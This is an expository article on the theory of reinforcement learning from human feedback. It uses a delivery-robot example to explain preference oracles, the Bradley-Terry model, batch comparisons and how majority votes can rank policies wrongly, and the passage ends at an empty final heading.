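# Human preference oracles that do not fully understand the agent or its environment, and what their feedback can teach

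## How an agent learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine to act well when nobody can write down a formula for acting well. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a formula, called a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the machine does. The machine learns by trial and error to maximise the total. In RLHF, a person instead compares examples of the machine's behaviour, usually two at a time, and picks the better one. The release of ChatGPT made the technique famous, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but many of its early applications were control problems such as video games and simulated robots.

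Theorists replace the human judge with a "preference oracle", a source of comparison labels that obeys stated mathematical rules. The rules matter because real judges often know less than the rules assume. For example, someone waiting for a parcel can tell a prompt delivery from a late one without knowing how the delivery robot picks its route. How much an agent can learn from such a judge is partly a mathematical question.

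### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot is at a depot with one parcel. The main road takes ten minutes. The canal path takes five, but it ends at a gate that is shut one day in five. If the gate is shut, the robot must either go round by the road, which takes another fifteen minutes, or wait half an hour for the gate to open. A delivery earns 5 points, and every five minutes on the way subtracts 1.

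A *state* is the situation in which the robot chooses (at the depot, at the open gate, or at the shut gate), and an *action* is what it does there. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, the canal path from the depot leads to an open gate with probability 0.8 and a shut one with probability 0.2. These probabilities are part of the environment, so the robot cannot change them. Training changes the *policy*, the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Suppose the robot starts with a policy of tossing a fair coin to choose its path at the depot and always going round when it finds the gate shut.

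One run from start to finish gives a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a part of one. The total reward of a trajectory is its *return*. (Many treatments discount rewards that arrive later. Here they all count in full.) To get the probability of a trajectory, multiply the chances along it, both the robot's and the environment's. The coin-tossing policy can produce three:

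| Trajectory | Probability | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main road | 0.5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Canal path, gate open | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Canal path, gate shut, round by the road | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The *value* of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it could produce, weighted by their probabilities. For the coin-tossing policy, that is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.2. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest possible value.

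Two further quantities measure how good a single action is. The *action value*, written Q, is the expected return of taking a given action in a given state and then following a stated policy. At the depot, the main road has an action value of 3, and the canal path has 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. These values depend on the policy followed afterwards. If the robot's policy were to wait at a shut gate, the unlucky canal run would return −2, the canal path's action value would drop to 2.8, and the main road would become the better choice, even with the same canal, gate and scoring. The *advantage* of an action is how much its action value exceeds the return the stated policy gets on average from the same state. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, write it as A = Q − V, where V is that average return. Under the coin-tossing policy, the canal path has an advantage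 of 3.4 − 3.2 = 0.2 and the main road has one of −0.2.

### The oracle and its single bit

Now suppose the robot receives no points. Its owner has preferences that the points would describe, but she has never written them down, and the robot cannot observe them. It can only show her two runs and ask which she likes better.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn this into a definition. A comparison oracle takes in two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and returns one bit, which is 1 if it prefers τ₁. The bit is random, and it comes out as 1 with probability

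σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₂) )

where r is the hidden return and σ is the *link function*, the curve that turns a difference in return into a probability. Both trajectories must come from actual runs of the agent, because people may struggle to judge artificial ones. The definition leaves open who or what the oracle is. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, mention a human evaluator, a language model or any black-box mechanism. Whatever it is, its label grades a whole run and names no action.

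In the most common choice of link function, the logistic curve, the definition becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)]))

Two of the robot's main-road runs have equal returns, so the formula gives each a 1/2 probability of being preferred. A canal run with the gate open beats a main-road run by 1 point, and the oracle prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. In a comparison against a canal run with the gate shut, the difference is 3 points and the oracle prefers the better run with probability about 0.95. The oracle therefore picks the worse run about 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1 point and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

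The formula depends only on the difference between two runs' returns. Adding ten points to every run leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. This does no harm, because the same policy is best either way. The scale does matter, however. Zhang and Ying multiply the return difference by a constant that represents the oracle's expertise. When the constant is 2 instead of 1, the oracle gets the one-point comparison right 88% of the time instead of 73%.

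The usual justification for the logistic curve is a theory of choice that goes back to the 1920s, which *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) summarises. In this theory, each option has a utility that everybody shares, each person adds a private quirk to it, and everybody picks the option with the larger sum. The link function therefore depends on an assumption about how the quirks vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the link function is the cumulative normal curve and the result is the probit model. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extremes, the link function is logistic and the result is Bradley-Terry.

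The oracle's mistakes are useful because they help show how much better one run is than another. Wang and colleagues prove that if the oracle always picked the run with the higher return, however slight the margin, the best policy could be impossible to determine. In the robot example, a faultless oracle would reveal only the order of the three runs (gate open, then main road, then gate shut). That order is the same whether a main-road run is worth 3 points or 3.9, but the main road beats the canal path's average of 3.4 only at the higher value. A noisy oracle also provides information about the margin, because its choices are less consistent when two runs have similar returns. But inferring the margin from how often the choices disagree requires knowing the link function, the curve that relates the two, and Wang and colleagues show that uncertainty between just two candidate link functions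 can also leave the best policy undetermined.

### Fitting a reward model

One way to use the labels is to reconstruct the missing reward function and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers had been learning from preferences this way for several years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. The modern version descends from that work.

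Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes in parallel. The agent acted in its environment and adjusted its policy to maximize *predicted* reward. A human compared pairs of short clips from those runs and could choose one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusted its predictions to fit all the human's choices so far under the Bradley-Terry formula. They liken the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

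The contractors received only a sentence or two of instruction about each task. They compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over an average pair. Between half an hour and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, and the humans judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had a ready reward function. The team also ran the experiments with a synthetic oracle, a program that looked up the true reward of both clips and always chose the higher. Theorists still use simulated judges like this because they can then measure how far the trained agent falls short.

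The agent fits the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot compares open-gate canal runs with main-road runs 100 times and prefers the canal run in 73. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of log(73/27), or 0.99. If she prefers the open-gate run to the shut-gate run in 95 of 100 comparisons, that difference is log(95/5), or 2.94. With the main road set at zero, the open-gate, main-road and shut-gate runs score about 0.99, 0 and −1.95, close to the true gaps of 1 and 3. The robot then tries both routes many times and finds the gate open on four days in five. Weighting the owner's scores by the frequencies it has observed, it gets an average of 0.40 for the canal path against 0 for the road.

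The same method is simpler for language models. The prompt is the state, and the model's complete answer is the action. In the standard setup, as Lambert describes it, there are no state transitions, so the answer is also the entire trajectory. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the judge, and a policy that moves far enough from that point will produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

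### Updating the policy directly

The other way skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best policy under the penalty just mentioned has an exact formula. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If β is 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by e, about 2.7. Solving the formula for r gives the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. The rescaling factor is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, leaving the probability of each human choice as a function of the policy alone. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as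 likely as possible, without trial and error.

Zhang and Ying point out in their 2024 paper that the derivation holds only when there is a single decision, or when each action leads to one certain next state, as when a language model appends a word to a text. It fails if a gate is sometimes shut, because the same action can then lead to different states. Their alternative is to change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, run the old and changed policies, and ask the oracle to compare pairs of runs. Applying the inverse of the link function to the share of votes for the changed policy's runs gives an estimate of the difference in value. The parameters then move in the direction of the change if the estimate is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the estimate. If a delivery robot raised its chance of taking the canal from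 0.5 to 0.6, its value would rise from 3.2 to 3.24, and it would have to detect that gain from the oracle's answers about individual trips. Their later algorithm, Sign-SZPO, uses only the direction of the majority vote, so it doesn't need a formula for the link function. The function must still increase with the return difference and treat the two runs symmetrically.

Developers use both reinforcement learning and direct methods. Lambert reports in the September 2026 edition of his book that reinforcement learning did slightly better in controlled comparisons on language models, but that developers keep using direct methods because they are much simpler to run.

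### What the standard model grants

The standard model assumes that the oracle sees every state and action in a trajectory, whereas a person watching a screen may see only some of them. It also assumes that the oracle scores the trajectory by its true return, the quantity that defines a policy's value, so no mistaken beliefs about the agent or the environment can affect its judgment. When the labels concern segments, the usual assumption is that the oracle adds up the reward within each segment and considers nothing else. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) attributes this assumption to most recent work and points to evidence that people do not judge this way.

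The last assumption is that the oracle's errors are random. It may pick the worse run, but the probability of this depends only on the difference in return and never exceeds one half. Its mistakes therefore don't favour any particular kind of behaviour, and as the question is repeated, the share of answers for each run approaches the probability given by the curve. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a less careful oracle by assuming that one answer in ten is a pure guess, which lowers the 0.95 for a three-point difference to about 0.91. These guesses are also random, so more labels still average them out. Later sections relax the assumptions that no mistaken beliefs affect the oracle's judgment and that its errors are random.

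## Why judging outcomes is easier than naming the best action

A preference oracle that does not fully understand the agent or its environment can compare the agent's runs but may not know which action is best. For example, the owner of a delivery robot can compare its runs even if she doesn't know which way it should turn at the depot.

The assumption is that the oracle can compare any two trajectories the agent has produced, but can't identify which action in a given state has the highest value if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The probability that it prefers one trajectory to the other depends only on their returns. Because the oracle is assumed not to know the best action, a learning algorithm may not ask for it. Some people may sometimes know the best action, but the algorithm has to work without being told.

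### What the best action depends on

Write Q* for the action value when the agent follows the best policy afterwards, and V* for the highest value it can get from a given state. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and V*(s′) is the largest Q* among the actions available in s′. So an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.

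The robot at the depot loses 1 point for the five minutes along the canal. If the gate is open, it then collects 5 points. If the gate is shut, its best move is to go round by the road, which leaves it 5 − 3 = 2 points. So Q* is −1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4 for the canal path and −2 + 5 = 3 for the main road.

To get this answer, the owner would need to know how often the gate is shut. If the probability is p, the canal path is worth 4 − 3p, and it beats the road only when p is below one third. She would also need to know what the robot does at a shut gate. If it waits there, the canal path is worth 4 − 6p and beats the road only when p is below one sixth. So if the gate is shut one day in five, the best turn at the depot depends on what the robot will later do at the gate.

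Third, the owner needs to know the true current state. Suppose the robot receives a signal each morning showing whether the gate is open, but the owner doesn't. The best action is to take the canal path if the gate is open and the road if it is shut, so she cannot name it without knowing which is true that day.

None of this matters when she compares two finished runs, because the trajectories already show whether the gate was open and what the robot did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) makes the same distinction in its definitions. It defines an action's value as an average over everything the environment and the policy might do next, while the oracle's label depends only on the runs being compared.

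No number of questions about given runs can close this gap. Two towns could have identical roads and canals, with the gate shut one day in five in the first and one day in two in the second. The same owner would compare any given pair of runs the same way in both towns, since her preferences haven't changed. But the canal path is worth 3.4 in the first town and 2.5 in the second, so the best action differs. The robot can't work out from her answers which town it is in, so it has to learn that from how often it finds the gate shut.

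### A ladder of oracles

Theorists have studied several kinds of oracle, and they differ greatly in how much of this knowledge they need.

| What the oracle does | What it must know besides its own preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Compares two finished trajectories | Nothing that the runs do not show |
| Compares two batches of trajectories | Nothing more, but it must judge an average over each batch |
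| Compares two actions in a state under a fixed continuation policy | The current state, the transition probabilities and the continuation policy |
| Compares two policies by their values | The transition probabilities and what each policy does in every state it may reach |
| Names the best action in each state | The current state, the transition probabilities and the best continuation |

An oracle that compares finished trajectories can be enough to find the best policy, provided the learner does the planning. Wang and colleagues give a procedure that converts the oracle's labels into rewards during training. The agent first generates one trajectory at random and keeps it as a reference. Whenever the learning algorithm needs a score for a new trajectory, the procedure checks all the reward functions that still fit the oracle's past answers. If they all give roughly the same difference in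 return between the new trajectory and the reference, it returns that difference without querying the oracle. Otherwise it has the oracle compare the two trajectories many times, estimates the difference in return from the share of votes, and discards the reward functions that don't fit.

The robot in the example has only two kinds of run to compare with a main-road reference, so its owner would soon run out of questions to answer. In general, the number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function might be and does not grow with the length of training. The agent needs as many runs as the same algorithm would need with real rewards. These results require a known link function whose slope never falls to zero.

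Knowledge of the environment can also come from elsewhere. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) assume the learner already has the transition probabilities and is told only which of two trajectories is preferred. They prove that the learner's total shortfall over T runs grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its average shortfall per run shrinks towards zero. In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, Mao, Fan and colleagues prove a √T guarantee for trajectory comparisons in a much broader setting, where the learner can use general function approximation.

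If the oracle compares batches of runs, the learner doesn't need a formula for the link function. A faultless oracle that compares single runs reveals only their order, which is not enough to choose between the road and the canal path. But in a large batch, the canal runs average about 3.4, so the oracle will prefer them to a batch of road runs averaging 3 and reject them against a batch averaging 3.9. The oracle can do this without knowing anything about the gate, because shut gates turn up in the batch about as often as they do in practice.

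Comparing two actions can demand far more of an oracle than comparing two runs. The comparison is easy if the oracle considers only immediate reward, as in one version of Wang and colleagues' model. The canal path then beats the road at the depot because it loses 1 point instead of 2, whatever happens at the gate, and the learner still has to work out the later consequences. If the label reflects action values, the oracle has to work out those consequences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes optimal action values as one of the two usual ways to model human preferences, the other being the reward function. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al.) treats comparisons of actions separately from comparisons of trajectories and presents a querying algorithm specifically for action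 comparisons.

A learner can improve its policy in rounds using an oracle that compares action values. In each round, it asks the oracle which action is best in each state, assuming the robot follows its current policy afterward, and then switches to those actions. Suppose the robot's initial policy is to wait at shut gates. In the first round, the oracle prefers the road to the canal path at the depot, with values of 3 and 2.8, and prefers going round a shut gate to waiting. In the second round, the robot would go round a shut gate, so the canal path is now worth 3.4 and the oracle prefers it to the road, which is still worth 3. The oracle's first answer about the depot was correct for the initial policy, but the robot chose the worse route by following it.

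An oracle that compares whole policies by value makes learning even simpler. The learner can change its policy a little, ask the oracle whether the value went up, and keep the change if it did. Zhang and Ying (2024) note that Tang and colleagues assume an oracle that ranks policies by value without error, which reduces the problem to deterministic optimisation. A person could hardly make these comparisons unaided, since a small change to a policy may barely alter its average return.

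The idea of asking for preferences state by state is much older than RLHF. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) cites a 1974 model in which Mitten started from preferences between "intermediate policies" at each state and looked for conditions under which an optimal policy exists.

If the oracle names the best action, the agent has almost nothing left to learn. It asks once in each state and copies the answer, without needing rewards, transition probabilities or trial and error. This oracle ranks highest because its answer takes so much knowledge to produce, but the answer isn't more informative in every respect. An agent told to take the canal path doesn't learn how much worse the road is, or which of two bad policies is less bad.

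### Learning backwards from the last step

With Zhang, Wei and Ying's method, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), an agent can identify the best action using an oracle that only compares batches of runs. The agent arranges the runs so that comparing their outcomes amounts to comparing actions.

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) presents an earlier algorithm with the same core. The agent can't see the reward, but it can compare policies that start from the same state. It does this using an existing algorithm for "dueling bandits", the problem of finding the best of several options when the only feedback is which of two did better.

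BSAD begins with the last decision in a run, when there is no later decision to worry about. Each state at that step becomes a contest between the available actions. The agent picks an action that might still be the best, given the results so far, and takes it on D separate visits to the state. It then picks the challenger with the best plausible chance of winning, and takes that on another D visits. The oracle sees the two batches, each containing only the part of the run from that state onwards, and says which has the higher average return. (Zhang and colleagues write M for the batch size.)

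The agent records a win for one action and a loss for the other. It also tracks a margin of error for each win rate, which shrinks with more contests. Once every state at that step has an action that beats each rival more than half the time, even after subtracting the margin, the agent fixes those actions and moves back one step. It holds the same contests there, following the fixed actions for the rest of each run. Once it has fixed the actions for the first step, it has a complete policy.

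The Bellman equation explains why this works. The agent's previous contests have already identified the best continuation policy, so the average return of a batch is an unbiased estimate of Q*. Because the agent carries out each action, the next states appear in the batch with their true frequencies, and nobody has to know the transition probabilities. The agent also observes the current state, so the oracle only has to judge how much it likes what happened, which it does know.

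The delivery robot makes its last decision at the shut gate. From there, runs that go round by the road score 2 points and runs that wait score −1, so the owner picks going round every time. The owner then compares batches of runs from the depot, in which the robot now goes round whenever it finds the gate shut. With 20 runs per batch, the canal batch has the higher average about 91% of the time, and with 50 runs, about 99%. Repeated comparisons therefore leave little doubt that the canal path is better.

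### What the method costs

The agent can hold a contest only in a state it has reached. A robot that always takes the canal path finds the gate shut one day in five. With a batch size of 20, one question about the shut gate requires 40 visits, or about 200 trips. To avoid wasting runs, BSAD spends the earlier steps of each run seeking states it has visited less often, so contests can proceed in all of them.

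Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BSAD finds the best policy. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of runs it needs is at most

S × A³ × H³ × R² × log(1/δ) / (Δ² × p²)

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, R is the largest possible return and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Δ is the gap in Q* between the best action and another one, and p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the state in question. The bound uses the state and action for which Δ × p is smallest. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the bound, and so does halving the chance of reaching the state.

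The formula assumes a batch size D of about R²/Δ². With smaller batches, the better action can lose most of its comparisons by chance, and repeating the question would then confirm the wrong action. In a simulated two-step problem where this happens, BSAD reached an inferior policy with batches of two and four runs, but the best policy with larger batches. As the batch size rose, the number of runs needed first fell, because the comparisons became clearer, and then rose, because each comparison used more runs.

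The number of questions is less of a concern. Let g be the amount by which the best action's chance of beating its closest rival exceeds one half. Settling one state takes on the order of A² × D × log(1/δ) / g² visits, and the oracle answers one question for every 2D visits. The batch size D cancels, leaving about A² × log(1/δ) / g² questions per state. Larger batches can even reduce the number of questions, because showing the oracle more before each answer can raise g.

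Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from human feedback is almost no harder than learning from rewards, apart from some extra factors of A and H. In their simulation, BSAD did almost as well as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that sees the rewards. But this comparison measures only the number of runs, not the oracle's labour. Their oracle always identifies the batch with the higher average, but a person who has watched 40 deliveries may not. They argue that comparing batches of a reasonable size should not be much harder than comparing single runs, since people who evaluate language models already read several answers from each. That seems plausible for a handful of answers, but less so when the verdict depends on whether a gate was shut in four or seven runs out of 20. A simulation cannot show whether people can reliably make such comparisons.

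The number of states is a more basic limit. A robot with a depot and a gate has few enough states to hold contests in all of them, but a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. Zhang and Ying raise this objection to the whole dueling approach in their 2024 paper and adjust the parameters of a policy instead.

### When the assumption does no harm, and when it asks too little

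Judging outcomes and naming the best action are the same task when there is only one decision to make, because the sum in the Bellman equation disappears and Q* is just the immediate reward. Wang and colleagues treat dueling bandits as this special case, with runs one step long. An oracle that prefers one complete answer from a language model to another has also said which action is better, provided that what matters is the answer itself and not what the reader does with it.

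The assumption is also harmless when the result of every action is certain and the oracle sees whole trajectories. If the canal gate never shut, preferring a canal run to a road run would be the same as recommending the canal path. Each sequence of actions from the depot would always give the same trajectory, so the agent could find the best run from the oracle's ranking alone and repeat it. Both conditions matter. For example, if a clip ended at the gate, the oracle would have to guess the rest.

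The assumption that people cannot name the best action can be too pessimistic for experts. A driving instructor often knows that the learner should brake, and can say so before anything has gone wrong. An algorithm that accepts only comparisons cannot use this advice. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) devotes a category to methods in which people suggest actions or change the agent's choices directly.

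Expertise also varies from state to state. If the robot's owner knows that the detour takes fifteen minutes and the wait takes thirty, she can name the right move at a shut gate, even though she cannot name the right turn at the depot. Decisions near the end of a task are often easier because there is less future to predict. BSAD would use about 200 trips to obtain her first comparison at the shut gate, when she could have given the answer outright. The assumption therefore makes more sense for particular states than for particular people.

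The assumption also allows for people who know what they want. The owner in the example has stable preferences over deliveries and lacks only facts about gates and robots. A record of when the gate was shut, together with the robot's plans for a shut gate, would let this owner name the best turn at the depot. That information wouldn't help a second owner who prefers a fast run to a quiet one, a quiet run to a cheap one, and a cheap run to a fast one. No set of returns can reproduce this cycle, so there is no highest-value policy. Wang and colleagues analyse such preferences separately, looking for a "von Neumann winner", a policy, possibly a random mixture, that no other policy beats more than half the time. One always exists, and they find it by solving a game between two players who each try to produce the run that the oracle will prefer.

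## When comparing runs ranks two policies the wrong way round

Comparisons can mislead an agent even when the oracle's preferences are orderly. Suppose the delivery robot waits whenever it finds the gate shut. The main road is then the better route, because it earns 3 points while the canal path averages 2.8. But an owner who always prefers the run with the higher return will choose the canal run in 80% of comparisons, because the gate is usually open. An owner who follows the Bradley-Terry model will choose it 59% of the time. Both owners score every run by its true return, and neither is mistaken about the robot or the gate.

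### A safe action and a risky one

A starker example has only one decision. The safe action always returns 1. The risky action returns 1.1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its average return is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is 1.01 lower than the safe action's.

An oracle that always picks the higher return favours the risky action in 90% of single comparisons. Taking a majority vote over more comparisons makes this wrong answer more likely, until it is practically certain. The vote picks the risky action 99.1% of the time with five comparisons and 99.97% with eleven.

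The safe action always gives the same return, so this vote depends only on whether the risky action's median return is higher. That median is 1.1, but a policy's value is its mean return. The median and the mean can rank two policies in opposite orders when returns are skewed by a rare outcome far from the usual ones.

The rare outcome can also be a large win, as in a counterexample from Zhang and Ying's work on Sign-SZPO, the algorithm that follows the majority vote. One policy always takes an action that returns 1. The other takes an action that returns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise gambles, getting 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The gamble is worth 1 on average, so the second policy is worth 2ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + ε and is always the better one. With a faultless oracle, its run wins the comparison with probability

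ε + 0.2 × (1 − ε) = 0.2 + 0.8ε

which is more than one half only when ε is above 3/8. If the second policy is better by a quarter of a point, it loses 60% of its comparisons. With a Bradley-Terry oracle, the threshold falls to 0.277.

Small changes to the example remove the problem. If the gamble paid 2 or 0 with equal probability, its average would still be 1, but the second policy would win more than half its comparisons for any positive ε. The same would happen if the second policy mixed the two certain actions and never gambled. Whether comparisons mislead therefore depends on the environment and the policies the agent compares, as well as on the oracle.

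Zhang and Ying trained simulated robots from comparisons of single runs but did not see this effect. They suggest that the returns were not very noisy, because actions in those simulations have mostly predictable results, and that the agents may still have been far enough from the best policy for the comparisons to favor the better of two policies.

### Why a sharper oracle can do worse

One might expect an oracle that makes fewer mistakes about runs to make fewer mistakes about policies. The safe and risky actions show that this can fail. Write

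ς(x) = σ(x) − ½

for the amount by which a return difference of x moves the preference probability away from an even chance. Averaging ς over the pairs of runs that two policies produce shows which policy wins more votes, and by how much. The risky action wins by 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses by 11 points the tenth, so its vote depends on how ς weighs a small win against a heavy loss. The table gives these weights for logistic link functions of different steepness, which is the constant that Zhang and Ying use for the oracle's expertise.

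| Oracle | Weight of a 0.1-point win | Weight of an 11-point loss | How often it prefers the risky action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steepness 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 48% |
| Steepness 1 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Steepness 10 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Always picks the higher return | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% |

In points, the loss is 110 times the size of the win, but no loss can count for more than half a vote, because a probability cannot fall below zero. At steepness 1, the loss counts 20 times as much as a win, which is enough to outweigh nine wins. At steepness 10, the oracle notices the small wins much more often, but the loss already counted for nearly half a vote and can't count for much more, so it counts only about twice as much as a win. The vote switches to the other policy at a steepness of about 2.2.

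If the link function were a straight line across the whole range of return differences, each extra point would change the probability of a vote by the same amount. Zhang and Ying show that the expected vote would then favour the policy with the higher value, whatever the batch size. For example, if the probability rose steadily from 0 at a difference of −11 to 1 at a difference of 11, the oracle would prefer the safe action 54.6% of the time. But such an oracle barely reacts to small differences. A 0.1-point lead would move it less than half a percentage point from an even chance, so detecting that lead would take a great many votes. A steeper link function produces a clear majority after fewer votes, but that majority is more likely to be wrong.

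A panel of judges can sharpen the oracle too. Zhang and Ying note that a majority vote among several oracles on each pair is equivalent to one oracle with a steeper link function, and they recommend this as a way to learn faster. Here it makes the learner prefer the wrong action. Suppose 101 people, each with a steepness of 1, judge every pair. If the learner counts all their individual votes, 47% go to the risky action and the safe action wins. If the learner counts only each panel's majority decision, the same votes give the risky action 62% of the pairs, because a panel's majority favors a small win about 69% of the time.

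### Showing more runs at once

Batches help because an average includes the rare loss at its full size. In a batch of up to 110 risky runs, one loss is enough to pull the average return below 1. A faultless oracle that compares a batch of D risky runs with a batch of D safe ones therefore prefers the safe batch unless every risky run wins, so it is right with probability

1 − 0.9ᴰ

This is 10% for single runs and 47% for batches of six. It first exceeds 50% with batches of seven, at 52%, and rises to 88% with batches of 20 and 99% with batches of 44.

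How the learner groups its runs can therefore matter more than how many it has. If it shows the oracle 140 pairs of runs one at a time, most of the oracle's answers will almost certainly favour the risky action. If it groups the same runs into seven pairs of batches, with 20 runs on each side, the majority will favour the safe action 99.4% of the time. Batches of seven runs are only just large enough for the oracle to favour the safe action more often than not, so a majority vote would need about 1,400 comparisons, or 10,000 risky runs, to be right 95% of the time.

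The necessary batch size depends on how rare the loss is. If the risky action returned −100 once in a hundred runs and 1.1 otherwise, the safe action would still be better, but the oracle would need batches of 69 to favour it more often than not, because smaller batches usually contain no loss. As batches grow, the distribution of their average returns approaches a normal distribution, whose mean and median are equal, so the vote favours the better action. Zhang and Ying accept that batches that large may be too much for a human to judge.

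### The distinguishability constant

Zhang and Ying measure this limit with the *distinguishability constant*, ε*_D. It is the smallest gap in value above which comparisons of batches of size D reliably favour the better policy. Formally, it is the smallest ε such that, for every pair of policies π₀ and π₁ with V(π₁) − V(π₀) ≥ ε,

E[ ς( r̄(B₁) − r̄(B₀) ) ] ≥ ½ × ς( (V(π₁) − V(π₀)) / 2 )

where B₀ and B₁ are batches of D runs from the two policies, r̄ is a batch's average return, and E is the average over all the batches the policies could produce. The left side is the better policy's expected margin in the vote, and the right side is the margin it needs.

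The published definition has the word "maximum" where this one has "smallest". Taken literally, there would be no maximum, because if a gap of one point is enough, so is any larger gap. The accompanying proof uses the "smallest" reading, showing that a particular gap is large enough and therefore that the constant is no larger than that gap.

The better policy must win by a margin because a bare majority may take too many votes to detect. With single runs and a steepness of 1, the safe action gets the right sign but fails this test. Its margin is 0.0275, and the definition requires

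½ × ς(1.01 / 2) = 0.062

A majority vote would need about 900 comparisons to favour the safe action 95% of the time. No two policies in this example differ in value by more than 1.01, so the definition guarantees nothing about any pair of them when the oracle sees one run from each. At a steepness of 0.1, the safe action's margin is slightly smaller, at 0.023, but still exceeds the required 0.006. In Zhang and Ying's counterexample with a faultless oracle, the better policy must win three-quarters of comparisons to pass, so its lead has to reach 0.69 instead of 3/8.

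Their upper bound on the constant shows how it depends on the batch size. If returns lie between 0 and H,

ε*_D ≤ (4H / √D) × √( 2 log( 2 / ς(H/√D) ) )

which is of order H/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof considers two cases. If the observed difference between the batch averages is at least half the true gap in value, the better policy's margin in the vote is at least ς of half the gap. If the observed difference is smaller than that, or has the wrong sign, it costs the better policy at most half a vote. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, makes the second case exponentially less likely as D grows. This is why halving the constant takes roughly four times as many runs per batch.

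The bound covers every environment whose returns fit the range, so it can be very loose for a particular one. In the safe and risky example, adding 10 points to every return changes no preferences but puts the returns between 0 and 11.1. With a steepness of 1 and single runs, the bound is then 74 points, far more than any possible gap. It falls to 1.01 only when batches contain nearly 18,000 runs, although the safe action passes the test against the risky one with batches of just two. The bound therefore describes how the limit shrinks as batches grow, but is little use for choosing a batch size. The constant also appears in Sign-SZPO's convergence theorem, as an error that more training does not remove.

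### Turning votes back into points

A majority vote throws away information. If the learner knows the link function, it can use the share of votes on each pair to work out how much better one run was. Suppose many people with a steepness of 1 judge the same two runs. When the risky run has won, 52.5% of them prefer it to the safe run, and inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives log(52.5/47.5) = 0.1. When the risky run has lost, the formula turns their tiny share of votes for it into −11. Averaging over the pairs gives

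0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−11) = −1.01

which is exactly the difference in value. The rare loss gets its full weight, and the agent doesn't need to show anyone a batch.

Zhang and Ying's earlier algorithm, zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG), works this way when it compares a policy with a slightly changed version. It asks M people about each pair of runs and has to convert each pair's vote share into a return difference before averaging. If the learner pooled all the votes before converting them, the risky action's share would be 47.2% and the estimate would be −0.11, about a ninth of the true gap. With a steepness of 10, the pooled share would be 66% and the estimate would be positive.

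The inversion works only because the judges sometimes disagree. A faultless oracle reveals only the order of the runs, as with the main road and the canal path, so no way of counting its votes on single runs can replace comparing batches. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves the same point with another example of a safe action and a gamble. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds that many kinds of non-logistic noise do not reveal the size of return differences either.

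### What the inversion costs

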